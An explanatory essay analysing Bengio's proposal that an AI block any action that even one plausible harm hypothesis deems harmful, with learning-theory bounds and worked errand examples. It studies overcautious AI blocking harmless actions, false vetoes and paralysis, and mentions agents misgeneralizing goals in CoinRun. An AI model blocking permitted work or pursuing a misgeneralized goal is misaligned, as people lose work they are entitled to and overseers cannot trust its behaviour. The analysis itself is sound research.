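# The cost of letting any plausible harm hypothesis block an AI's action

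## The rule that lets any one harm hypothesis block an action

An AI system meant to avoid harm needs an account of what harm is and which actions cause it. It learns much of that account from examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one account. One response is to keep every account that fits the evidence and let the system act only when the action is harmless under all of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a rule of this kind in a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. The rule prevents any harm that the correct account predicts, provided that account is among those the system keeps, but it also blocks many actions that would have hurt nobody.

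### One set of examples, several concepts

*Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, illustrates the difficulty with a number game. One player thinks of a category of numbers, and the other asks whether seven particular numbers belong to it. The answers are yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28. Several rules fit these answers, including "all odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "primes from 3 to 19" and the rather unhelpful "3, 5, 13, 19 and nothing else".

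The seven answers alone cannot settle which category the first player meant, and the choice matters for many new numbers. The number 8 falls outside all four categories. The number 7 belongs to the first three but is missing from the bare list. The number 9 belongs to two of the four, since it is odd and in range but not prime. The number 9 to the power 999 is odd and belongs only to the first category.

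If "yes" means "harmless", a learner that settles on the simplest category will treat 9 to the power 999 as safe, although it is nothing like the numbers in the examples. Arbital's remedy is a conservative concept, which is still simple but includes as few things as possible. Its example is an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. The simplest boundary between the two groups need not exclude poison. An AI shown a burrito laced with botulinum may learn to avoid botulinum, but not ricin or radioactive iodine. A narrow boundary around five safe burritos excludes all of these without anyone having to list them. The concept must also be simple so that the boundary leaves room for a sixth burrito. The most conservative concept would be a list of the past examples, which would rule out anything new the AI could cook.

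Real concepts behave like the number categories. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping, and the definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain all occurred together. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest them. "The heart stops" and "the brain dies" fit the old cases equally well, but only the first counts a patient as dead during a heart transplant. An AI that took both definitions seriously, and refused to do anything that either one counts as killing, would arrest nobody, but it would also refuse to help with the transplant.

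There is experimental evidence that a trained system can learn the wrong concept without any outward sign during training. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the training levels always have a coin at the far right. Franklin and colleagues recount that when researchers moved the coin, the trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers underspecification as a possible cause of such failures. A deep network can learn many patterns that explain the training data equally well, so developers may have to supply extra information to distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma, which states that if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. Some training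 runs will produce the right goal by luck, but nobody can tell which ones from behaviour in training alone.

### The rule and its terms

A *harm hypothesis* is a candidate account of which actions in a situation cause harm. It gives each action either a yes-or-no verdict or a probability of causing harm. If it gives probabilities, the designers set a limit above which an action counts as harmful. Two harm hypotheses can differ over what harm means, as the two definitions of death do. They can also share a definition but differ over how the world works, such as whether grapefruit juice makes a certain tablet toxic.

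The *plausible set* contains the harm hypotheses that the system still takes seriously, given its evidence and some cut-off, the *plausibility threshold*. The *single-hypothesis veto* forbids an action if the action is harmful under even one member of that set. Write h(a) = 1 if action a is harmful under hypothesis h, and h(a) = 0 if it is harmless. The *permitted set* is then

{ a : h(a) = 0 for every h in the plausible set }.

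When the permitted set is empty, the system falls back on a *default action*, such as stopping, refusing or handing over to a person, which may itself cause harm. In the number game, a system with all four categories in its plausible set can only ever use the numbers it has already seen, which are 3, 5, 13 and 19. Removing the bare list from the plausible set would let it use 7, 11 and 17 as well.

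A less abstract case is an AI system that runs errands for an elderly woman at home. It was trained on easy examples, with beatings and poisonings labeled harmful and cooked meals and posted letters labeled harmless. Three harm hypotheses fit these examples. The *injury* hypothesis is that an action is harmful if it damages her body at all. The *consent* hypothesis is that an action is harmful if it goes against her wishes, and the *welfare* hypothesis is that it is harmful if it leaves her worse off on balance.

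| Action | Injury | Consent | Welfare | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind her of a tablet, as she asked | harmless | harmless | harmless | permitted |
| Order her usual groceries | harmless | harmless | harmless | permitted |
| Book the flu jab she asked for | harmful | harmless | harmless | contested |
| Tell her daughter, against her wishes, that she missed a dose | harmless | harmful | harmless | contested |
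| Order the cigarettes she asked for | harmful | harmless | harmful | contested |
| Secretly double her sleeping pills | harmful | harmful | harmful | unanimously condemned |

A *contested action* is harmful under some hypotheses in the plausible set and harmless under others. The veto blocks all three contested actions and the sleeping pills, leaving two of the six errands.

How much of that is a loss depends on which hypothesis is true. If the welfare hypothesis is true, the pills and the cigarettes are harmful, and the rule should block them. The flu jab and the call to the daughter are harmless, so the vetoes on them are *false vetoes*. The *conservatism cost* is the value lost when false vetoes remove useful actions. If the set contains the true hypothesis, any action that is harmful under every hypothesis is in fact harmful, so only contested actions that are in fact harmless can add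 to this cost.

If consent is the true hypothesis, the false vetoes are on the jab and the cigarettes instead. If injury is true, the only false veto is on the call. The system therefore cannot tell from the table which of its vetoes are false. To do that, it would have to know which hypothesis is true, and then it would not need the other two.

The number of blocked actions is also not a good measure of the loss. Suppose the welfare hypothesis is still the true one, and the jab is worth 10, the call 4 and each permitted errand 3. If the system has time for everything, blocking the jab and the call loses 14. If it has time for only one errand, it does one worth 3 instead of booking the jab, so the loss is 7. The false veto on the call would by itself lose nothing in that case, because the system would have booked the jab anyway.

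### Bengio's safety argument

Bengio's argument for the veto assumes that the correct hypothesis, which he calls H*, is in the plausible set. If no hypothesis in that set predicts that an action causes major harm, then H* doesn't predict it either, and the system can go ahead. The system doesn't need to find out which hypothesis is H*.

The rule in that post concerns major harm, and the post gives human deaths as the example. If the woman's errand-runner vetoed only actions that might kill her, the call to her daughter would not be in dispute. With a lower threshold for harm, more actions count as harmful under at least one hypothesis, so the rule blocks more of them.

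Why not let the hypotheses vote? Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, answer with a committee of wise humans. Each member has a theory that fits the data, one unknown member is right, and each estimates the probability that an action will do harm. Averaging the estimates works if the majority sides with the correct member. If the correct member is outnumbered, the committee can approve a harmful action. Going by the most pessimistic estimate avoids this, since the correct member's estimate cannot be higher. In the errand table, if consent is the true hypothesis, a majority vote would ring the daughter. The veto would not. (Some members are wiser than others, and the paper's Bayesian guardrail adjusts for how plausible each theory is.)

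The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its two premises. The first is that the set of hypotheses contains the true one. Bengio's reason is that the hypotheses are computer programs of any size and form, so a correct explanation, or at least one that a human could conceive, should be among them. The data should not eliminate it, provided they are genuine and not consistently wrong. The qualification about human conception weakens the guarantee, because if H* is only the best theory that people could put together, the guarantee does not extend to a harm that no such theory predicts. The 2024 paper states the premise more formally, as a requirement that the true theory start with a prior probability above zero.

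A working system would have to approximate the plausible set with a neural network, which can miss a hypothesis that belongs in the set or include one that does not. Bengio considers missing hypotheses the serious danger, and one that is hard to fix, because sampling from the network will hardly ever turn up a hypothesis to which the network gives almost no probability. Part of the answer in his post is to have the AI absorb the theories that humans have already written down, so that it misses only what humans miss too. He is less concerned about spurious hypotheses, which "would not be too worrisome" because H* is still in the set and the system merely becomes more cautious than it should be. This is right about safety, but every false veto comes from a hypothesis that is wrong about the action in question, so spurious hypotheses can still lead the system to block actions it should allow.

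The second premise is that the system can tell what each hypothesis predicts. This is trivial for "all odd numbers" but not for a theory of the world encoded in a neural network's weights, because no part of the network is labelled as the answer to "does this action cause harm?". Bengio suggests training the AI to produce hypotheses that translate into natural language and back with little loss, or at least hypotheses built from concepts that people can interpret. More than two years later, the problem is still open. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the latest version of the programme, as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model's outputs to reflect its internal beliefs faithfully. Their design makes the model reason through explicit statements in natural language, but they concede that this is only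 a partial fix, because the model's internal representations could still hold beliefs that the statements leave out. They also leave open whether the system's data contain enough information for it to recognise the relevant hazards, a doubt that bears on the first premise.

Both premises are assumptions, and there is good reason to worry about them. If either fails, the system may carry out a harmful action that it judges harmless under every hypothesis it considers, and it will still wrongly block some harmless actions.

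### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at the company Aligned AI, encountered the same difficulty in his work on AI goals. He uses the term *concept extrapolation* for safely extending a concept learned in one setting to situations unlike the training data. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, on AXRP, he gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people labeled "happy" and unsmiling people labeled "sad", with the labels written on the pictures. The AI then gains the ability to change the writing, so the captions no longer have to match the faces. It should therefore generate both readings of its goal as candidates, one based on the face and one on the caption. It can then choose between them or, in Armstrong's phrase, become conservative across them. *CoinRun* (2023)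 applies this approach to the platform game of the same name, using an algorithm that draws on diversification, the practice of training several models and then picking the most appropriate.

Armstrong thinks it is harder to get the right extrapolation among the candidates than to choose it from them, which is also Bengio's first premise. They differ on what to do with the candidates. Armstrong proposes a conservative combination, which he calls a placeholder more than a full method. The AI takes the logarithm of each candidate goal, adds the logarithms, and pursues the total. Diminishing returns then push it to give every candidate a fair amount of what that candidate rewards. The other candidates can outweigh a bad one in this blend, but not under a veto.

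An objection from the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, shows the difference. For any concept and any quantity that keeps reaching new values, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, there is a variant of the concept that fits all the evidence so far but flips to its opposite at the next block. Armstrong replies that such variants are more complicated than the plain concept, and that nothing in people's behaviour or stated preferences suggests them. He adds that they tend to cancel out, because for every variant that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. The points about complexity and evidence also help the veto, since they are reasons to keep odd hypotheses out of the plausible set. Cancelling doesn't help, because a single plausible hypothesis under which everything becomes harmful at the next block is enough to stop the system altogether, however harmless everything is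 under the others.

The rule's usefulness depends on how many hypotheses are in the set and how much they differ in which actions they count as harmful. With three sensible hypotheses, the only actions left to the errand-runner were the reminder and the groceries. With thirty, there might be even fewer useful actions left.

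## How the permitted set shrinks as hypotheses are added

Adding a harm hypothesis to the plausible set can shrink the permitted set or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it, because a permitted action must be harmless under every hypothesis. Suppose the errand-runner gains a fourth hypothesis, under which booking the flu jab is harmless. The rule still blocks the booking because it is harmful under the injury hypothesis. If buying the weekly groceries is harmful under the new hypothesis, perhaps because they contain too much salt, the rule now blocks that too.

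The size of the loss depends on overlap, meaning how many of the new vetoes fall on actions that the rule was already blocking.

### The arithmetic of overlapping vetoes

Let pᵢ be the share of candidate actions that are harmful under hypothesis i. The permitted share cannot exceed 1 − max pᵢ, because the hypothesis with the most vetoes removes that many actions by itself. The share reaches this upper limit when all the other vetoes fall on actions that this one hypothesis already blocks. It cannot drop below max(0, 1 − Σpᵢ), which is what remains when the vetoes overlap as little as possible. If the vetoes are statistically independent, so that an action's status under some hypotheses gives no clue to its status under the others, the permitted share is the product

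(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

In the errand table, three of the six errands are harmful under the injury hypothesis, two under consent and two under welfare. Between 0% and 50% of the errands could remain permitted, depending on how much the vetoes overlap, and independent vetoes would leave 22%. The actual figure is 33%, because all three hypotheses veto the sleeping pills and two veto the cigarettes.

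Those are heavy vetoes. Suppose instead that only 2% of actions are harmful under each hypothesis:

| Hypotheses | Least possible overlap | Independent vetoes | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% permitted | 81.7% | 98% |
| 50 | 0% | 36.4% | 98% |
| 100 | 0% | 13.3% | 98% |
| 500 | 0% | about 0.004% | 98% |

How much the permitted set shrinks depends on how much the hypotheses overlap, as well as how many there are. A hundred near-copies of one hypothesis block about the same actions as the original, while fifty hypotheses that each rule out different actions can together block everything. The same is true of safety filters stacked around a language model. Harm hypotheses that fit the same training examples will overlap on obvious cases such as poisonings, where a veto prevents nothing useful. There is less reason to expect overlap on unfamiliar actions, where the hypotheses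 have no shared examples to make them agree.

Plans are less likely to pass than single actions. With ten independent hypotheses, a single step has an 81.7% chance of passing. If a plan has twenty steps and each passes or fails independently, the plan passes about 1.8% of the time, the same chance a single action has of passing 200 such hypotheses. But the steps of a real plan usually have something in common. If the only dispute is over a drug that every step uses, the steps pass or fail together, and the plan is as likely to pass as a single step.

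### Shrinkage without paralysis

A system does not need most of its options. If it has 1,000 candidate actions and 100 independent hypotheses, about 133 actions remain. If the vetoes are unrelated to how valuable an action is, each action has a 13.3% chance of being permitted, so the best permitted action is, on average, the seventh or eighth most valuable of the thousand.

How much value the rule loses depends on how quickly value falls near the top of the ranked list of actions. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 1,000 actions is worth about 99.9 and the best of 133 about 99.3, so the rule loses almost nothing by blocking 867 actions. If value halves with each place on the list, the eighth-best action is worth less than 1% of the best.

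Paralysis begins when the permitted set contains no action except the default. If each of 500 hypotheses independently blocks 2% of actions, the expected number of survivors among 1,000 actions is 0.04, and the chance that none survive is about 96%. Generating more candidate actions delays paralysis only slightly. Another 114 hypotheses cut the permitted share by a factor of ten, which cancels the benefit of generating ten times as many actions.

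The weak point here is the assumption that vetoes are unrelated to value. Hypotheses that fit the same examples tend to give the same verdicts close to those examples and different verdicts far from them. In the number game, three of the four categories contained 7, but only one contained 9 to the power 999. A new treatment or an untried engineering design is also far from the known examples, so it is more likely to be vetoed, and it may also be the most valuable option.

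Suppose 900 of the 1,000 actions are routine and 100 are novel, and each hypothesis vetoes 1% of the routine actions and 11% of the novel ones. The average is still 2%. If the vetoes are independent within each group, 100 hypotheses leave about 330 routine actions, so the permitted set is more than twice as large as before. The expected number of novel actions left is less than 0.001. If the novel actions include a cure and the routine ones are reminders to take aspirin, counting permitted actions would make the second system look better than the first, even though it almost certainly blocks the cure.

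### Why the plausible set cannot include everything

Admitting every possible harm predicate, meaning every way of dividing the actions into harmful and harmless, ensures that the true hypothesis is included but blocks every action. With n actions, there are 2ⁿ such predicates. For each action, one of them classifies that action alone as harmful, which is enough to veto it.

After the system learns the correct labels of m of the n actions, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ predicates still fit, and each unlabelled action is harmful under exactly half of them. With ten actions and six labels, for example, sixteen predicates remain, and each of the four unlabelled actions is harmful under eight of them. The system may therefore take only the actions it has seen labelled harmless. A majority vote among the remaining predicates would do no better, because it would tie on every unlabelled action.

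This is awkward for Bengio's first premise, which relies on admitting programs of any size and form, and so admits all these predicates too. Labels alone cannot rule them out, so the system needs a prior preference among hypotheses, such as for simpler ones, and a plausibility threshold that excludes most of the predicates.

### Selective classification

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the unanimity rule when the hypotheses are limited from the start. A learner begins with a class F of hypotheses, one of which classifies every input correctly. It receives m correctly labelled examples, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, and keeps the hypotheses that fit all of them, called the *version space*. It classifies a new input if these hypotheses all agree on the label and declines otherwise. Its *coverage*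 is the share of new inputs from the same distribution that it classifies.

The answers are always right, for the same reason as in Bengio's argument. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no learner with the same guarantee can have higher coverage. If another learner answered "harmless" for an action on which two surviving hypotheses disagree, it could be wrong, because the examples could have been the same if the action were harmful. No rule can therefore eliminate the false vetoes on contested actions unless it accepts some chance of error or uses further information.

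For a finite class they also bound the coverage from below. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, it is at least

1 − (1/m) · ( (ln 2) · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ) ),

where |F| is the number of hypotheses and |X| the number of possible inputs. Take 100 hypotheses, more than 100 possible inputs and δ = 5%. With 1,000 examples the guaranteed coverage is 92.8%, so at most 7.2% of actions are contested. With 100 examples it is 27.7%, and with 70 the formula guarantees nothing.

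Coverage includes both permitted actions and actions that are harmful under every hypothesis, so the bound directly limits the contested share, not the permitted share. If 60% of actions are in fact harmless and at most 7.2% are contested, at least 52.8% are permitted.

The unanimous learner's bound worsens in proportion to the number of hypotheses, while the error bound for an ordinary learner, which always answers, grows only with the logarithm of that number. With a million hypotheses, about 340 examples are enough to keep an ordinary learner's error below 5%, with 95% confidence. The unanimous learner needs more than 690,000 before the formula guarantees any coverage at all. The gap arises because the proof must cover every group of hypotheses that could survive together and disagree too often. A million hypotheses form 2 to the power 1,000,000 groups, so even the logarithm of the number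 of groups is proportional to the number of hypotheses.

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor for some classes, so a better proof would not remove the problem in general. Their example is a class in which each hypothesis picks out exactly one input. In terms of harm, exactly one action is harmful under each hypothesis, and no two hypotheses share the same action. Seeing that an action is harmless therefore eliminates only one hypothesis, and all the other vetoes remain. This case corresponds to the table column with the least possible overlap.

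With an infinite class of hypotheses, coverage can stay at zero however many examples the learner has. Suppose all the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight boundary between them, and the learner knows only that the boundary is straight. A new point between two neighbouring examples on an arc lies beyond the straight segment that joins them, so some line that fits every example separates the new point from the examples on its arc. Every new point is therefore contested. An ordinary learner can do well on the same problem, since almost any line between the arcs that fits many examples will be nearly right.

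The arcs are a contrived distribution, and El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain substantial coverage for linear classifiers when the inputs form a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. What matters there is how many of the examples do real work. Let n̂ be the size of the smallest subset of the examples that eliminates the same hypotheses as the whole sample. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ the contested share is at most

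(10 · n̂ · ln(em/n̂) + 4 · ln(2/δ)) / m.

If twenty of the examples are enough to rule out every hypothesis that the full set rules out, and δ is 5%, the formula gives at most 14.6% of cases contested with 10,000 examples and 1.9% with 100,000. The formula does not depend on the number of hypotheses, which may be infinite.

An agent that chooses its own actions breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution, because it looks for actions that score well on its task, and these need not resemble the labelled examples. The guarantee of no errors still holds, because it applies to each input separately as long as the labels are correct and the true hypothesis is in the class. But the coverage guarantee applies only to actions drawn the way the examples were drawn. Even with guaranteed coverage of 92.8%, nearly every action the agent would choose could fall in the other 7.2%.

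Later work on changed distributions helps only a little. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) allows arbitrary test inputs, but argues that the learner then needs both the option to abstain and the whole unlabelled test set in advance. An agent may be able to list its options for the next decision, but it could hardly do so for the next year. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) requires the learner to abstain rarely on fresh samples from the *training* distribution, since otherwise it could meet the error guarantee by always abstaining. But most of the abstentions that make an agent less useful are on unfamiliar actions, which this requirement does not cover.

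### "Knows what it knows"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. In its KWIK framework, inputs may arrive in any order, even one an adversary chooses. For each input, the learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", and after an "I don't know" it observes the correct answer. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run. The aim is to keep the total number of "I don't know" outputs small, however long the run lasts.

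For a finite class H with noise-free answers, the learner can again answer only when all remaining hypotheses agree. When they disagree, it says "I don't know" and is told the correct answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so the learner says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. The errand-runner with three hypotheses would say it at most twice. If welfare is the true hypothesis, learning that the flu jab is harmless eliminates injury, and learning that the call to the daughter is harmless eliminates consent.

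In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict which groups of regulars will fight. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and memorising the outcome for each group could take 1,024 "I don't know" outputs. But there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so predicting only when all the remaining pairs agree takes at most 89.

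That bound is practical for 90 hypotheses but useless for very large classes. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, show that it is tight when, whichever hypotheses remain, there is an input on which one disagrees with all the others, because the correct answer may then eliminate only that one. If the hypotheses always split evenly, each answer removes half of them, and a thousand hypotheses take about ten questions. Disagreements in which a single hypothesis vetoes an action that 999 others permit can therefore be the slowest to resolve.

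Suppose a machine has twenty switches and exactly one of the million or so combinations is dangerous. A learner that assumes every combination is safe until it learns otherwise makes one mistake, while one that must never be wrong may have to answer "I don't know" 1,048,575 times. Li and colleagues report a similar gap for rules that require several conditions to be met together, a natural form for a hypothesis about drug interactions.

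Sayedi and colleagues calculate how much allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of "I don't know" outputs a learner needs. A learner that may make one mistake needs about √(2|H|), and one that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k + 1)). For a million hypotheses, the number falls from 999,999 to about 1,400 with one mistake and at most 300 with two. This is an excellent trade for a spam filter, but in the machine with the switches, the one mistake is the accident the veto was meant to prevent.

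KWIK suits an agent better than selective classification in one respect, because its bound holds even when the learner's own behaviour affects which inputs it meets. But when the veto blocks an action, the agent takes the default action or a permitted one instead, so it doesn't observe what the blocked action would have done. The actions it does take provide very little evidence about which hypothesis is right. If the hypotheses give yes-or-no verdicts, a permitted action is harmless under all of them, so a harmless outcome eliminates none. (A harmful outcome would eliminate all of them and show that the true hypothesis was not in the set.) An agent that learns only from its own experience could therefore keep the same false vetoes for ever.

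In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call avoiding catastrophe hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, since any untried action might be disastrous. The agent therefore needs a mentor who can answer its questions. They prove that even with a mentor, an algorithm in general either keeps asking at a rate that never approaches zero or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a learnable class and what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

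The answers must also be correct, and a person asked about an unfamiliar action may not know. If harm is a matter of chance, one observation can't establish how likely it is. Li and colleagues bound the number of trials needed to learn a single probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, by (1/2ε²) · ln(2/δ). By that formula, learning the chance that one kind of action does harm to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 trials. For each trial, someone would have to perform the disputed action and observe the outcome, or run a simulation good enough to stand in for it.

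The framework also relies on Bengio's first premise, that the true hypothesis is in the class. Li and colleagues leave the case where it is outside the class as an open problem. They still require the limit on "I don't know" outputs to hold in that case, but any other answers may be wrong.

### The disagreement coefficient

A measure that Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007 captures overlap better than a count of hypotheses does. It starts from the hypotheses that are nearly right. Let B(f\*, r) be the set of hypotheses in the class that differ from the true hypothesis f\* on at most a share r of inputs. Each of them is wrong at most r of the time, but they may be wrong in different places, so the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree can be much larger than r. The *disagreement coefficient* compares the two:

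θ(r₀) = the largest value, over all r > r₀, of (contested share within B(f\*, r)) / r, or 1 if that is greater.

Strictly, θ is the supremum, since there may be no largest value. *Activized Learning* (2011) informally describes θ as the rate at which the region of disagreement shrinks, relative to the distance from the true hypothesis. If r is above r₀ and every surviving hypothesis is wrong at most a fraction r of the time, the contested share is at most θ · r.

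If a drug is harmful above 50 milligrams and doses are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every hypothesis that puts the limit between 48 and 52 is wrong about at most 2% of doses. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, but they disagree only about doses between 48 and 52, which make up 4% of the range. The disputed share is twice the maximum error, and this ratio never exceeds 2 for smaller errors. If a hundred hypotheses each wrongly block an independent 2% of harmless actions, together they block 86.7% of those actions, a ratio of about 43. In the example of the machine and its switches, any two hypotheses differ on only two combinations in a million, but together the hypotheses dispute every combination, so the ratio is above 500,000.

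More realistic classes fall in between. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions, Wiener and colleagues cite a value within a factor of four of π√k when r₀ is small enough. In 100 dimensions, that is between about 8 and 126. If every surviving hypothesis is wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs, then at most about 13% of inputs are contested.

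The number of questions a learner must ask also depends on the coefficient. A simple procedure from 1994, by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, requests a label only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, as the errand-runner would if it consulted somebody about every contested action. According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), after roughly θ · d · log(1/ε) such requests, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, every surviving hypothesis should be wrong at most a share ε of the time. Here θ is the coefficient and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. A class with a small coefficient therefore has fewer contested actions and needs fewer questions to settle them. Researchers still use the coefficient, and *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on it for decision trees.

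These results again assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, correct answers on request and a true hypothesis in the class. The coefficient depends on the distribution, which an agent can change by trying to do its job well. If patients benefit from the strongest dose that is still safe, an agent treating them will mostly consider doses close to 50 milligrams. The limits still range from 48 to 52 milligrams, but most of the doses it considers are now contested, up from 4%. It can still give 48 milligrams, and the patient loses only the benefit of the last two milligrams.

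## Setting the plausibility threshold with Bayesian evidence

A system that starts with many harm hypotheses needs a way to remove the veto from wrong hypotheses but not from the right one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., conference version 2025) uses the evidence for each hypothesis to decide whether it keeps its veto. The plausibility threshold α sets how far a hypothesis can fall behind the others in support before it loses its veto. With a low α, the true hypothesis will probably keep its veto, but so will many false ones.

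### Prior, posterior and the set I^α

Each hypothesis starts with a *prior*, a weight for how credible it is before any data arrive. The weights add up to 1. Each hypothesis also gives a probability to every possible observation. After an observation, the system multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The result is the *posterior*:

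P(i | Z) = P(i) · Pᵢ(Z) / Σⱼ P(j) · Pⱼ(Z),

where Z is the data so far and Pᵢ(Z) is the probability of those data under hypothesis i.

Suppose the errand-runner starts with weights of 0.5 for injury, 0.3 for consent and 0.2 for welfare, and then a nurse approves the flu jab. If her approval had a 10% probability under injury and a 90% probability under each of the others, the new weights are 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36, so injury now has the smallest weight instead of the largest.

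To decide who keeps a veto, Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and go down the list. A hypothesis stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything above it. They call the resulting plausible set I^α. The nth hypothesis on the list belongs to it if

P(n) ≥ α · (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)).

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total |
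|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Welfare | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Injury | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With α = 0.05, all three hypotheses can still block actions, so the jab remains blocked. With α = 0.2, the injury hypothesis can no longer block actions, and the system may book the jab. With α = 0.5, the welfare hypothesis can't block actions either, and the system may also order the cigarettes. If the welfare hypothesis is true, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 stops a false hypothesis from blocking the jab, but raising it to 0.5 allows a harmful action.

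A fixed cut-off on the weights would be simpler, but it could leave the set empty. If 1,024 hypotheses have equal weight, none reaches 0.1. The set I^α always contains the leading hypothesis, and at α = 1 it contains only that one. With 1,024 equal hypotheses and α = 0.1, it contains ten, since the tenth has exactly a tenth of the running total. Only the tie-breaking rule determines which ten are included, so if the order is random, the true hypothesis has about a 1% chance of being among them.

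### The guarantee

A run of unlikely observations can lower the posterior weight of a true hypothesis, and the threshold has to allow for that. Proposition 4.2 limits how far the weight is likely to fall. Let i\* be the true hypothesis and δ the chance of failure that the designers accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of i\* never drops below δ · P(i\*), however long the system runs.

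The proof uses the reciprocal of that weight, 1 / P(i\* | Z). When the data really come from i\*, this number does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that never makes money in expectation. If the price had more than a 5% chance of reaching twenty times its starting value, a buyer could hold the share until then, sell, and make a profit on average. So the chance is at most 5%, which means the true hypothesis's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior value.

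Proposition 4.4 turns this into a rule for α. If

α < δ · P(i\*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis belongs to I^α at every time step. The argument takes one more line. The running total never exceeds 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α passes the test.

Proposition 4.5 draws the conclusion about harm. Write H = 1 for the event that harm occurs and x for the situation together with the action under consideration. Under the same condition on α, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every x,

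P(H = 1 | Z, i\*, x) ≤ max over i in I^α of P(H = 1 | Z, i, x).

The true probability of harm is no higher than the most pessimistic estimate in the set, so the system can apply the single-hypothesis veto by rejecting any action for which that estimate exceeds some limit C.

The δ covers the entire run, so a system that takes a million actions has the same 5% chance of losing the true hypothesis at some point as a system that takes ten. This remains true when the agent chooses its own actions, a case in which the coverage guarantee for selective classification did not hold. But δ is only the chance that the bound fails. While the bound holds, each permitted action may still do harm with a probability of up to C, and those risks add up.

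Proposition 4.3 gives a simpler bound that needs no plausible set. It divides the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability among all the hypotheses by δ · P(i\*). With 1,024 equal priors and δ = 5%, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.5 and a harm probability of one in a thousand already raises the bound to about 10, which is too high to be useful because a probability can't exceed 1. Restricting the maximum to the plausible set I^α avoids this.

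The limit on how far the true hypothesis's weight can fall can't be improved much. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1% and a single rival has the other 99%. One possible first observation has a probability of 100% under the rival and 5% under the true hypothesis, so it occurs in 5% of runs. When it does, the weight of the true hypothesis drops to about 0.05%, a twentieth of its prior, and stays there because the two hypotheses make identical predictions from then on. The system keeps the true hypothesis in those runs only if α is set low enough to include it.

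### What independent data would add

The result is stronger if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Proposition 3.1 shows that the posterior weight of the truth then tends to 1, provided that no two hypotheses predict the same distribution of observations. (That condition fails for "harm occurs" and "harm is recorded" as long as the records are accurate.)

Under these assumptions, the system does not need α and δ. For each action, it finds the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Proposition 3.3 states that after some finite number of observations, the harm probability under this cautious hypothesis is at least as high as under the true hypothesis. This is because once the true hypothesis has the largest weight, another hypothesis can have a higher product only if its harm probability is higher.

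The proposition gives no number for "some finite number of observations", so nobody can use it to tell whether a system has reached that point. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true hypothesis over a rival by the relative entropy between their predictions, a measure of how easily the two can be distinguished using data. If a rival predicts nearly the same things as the true hypothesis, it therefore takes many observations to make that rival improbable.

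The rule for independent data can still produce false vetoes, and the safer an action is, the less plausible a hypothesis needs to be to block it. The rule selects the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. Suppose the true hypothesis has nearly all the weight and the action has a true harm probability of one in a thousand. A rival under which harm is certain then needs a weight of just over 0.1% to be selected. If the action is perfectly safe, the product for the true hypothesis is zero, so any rival with a positive weight and a positive harm probability has a larger product.

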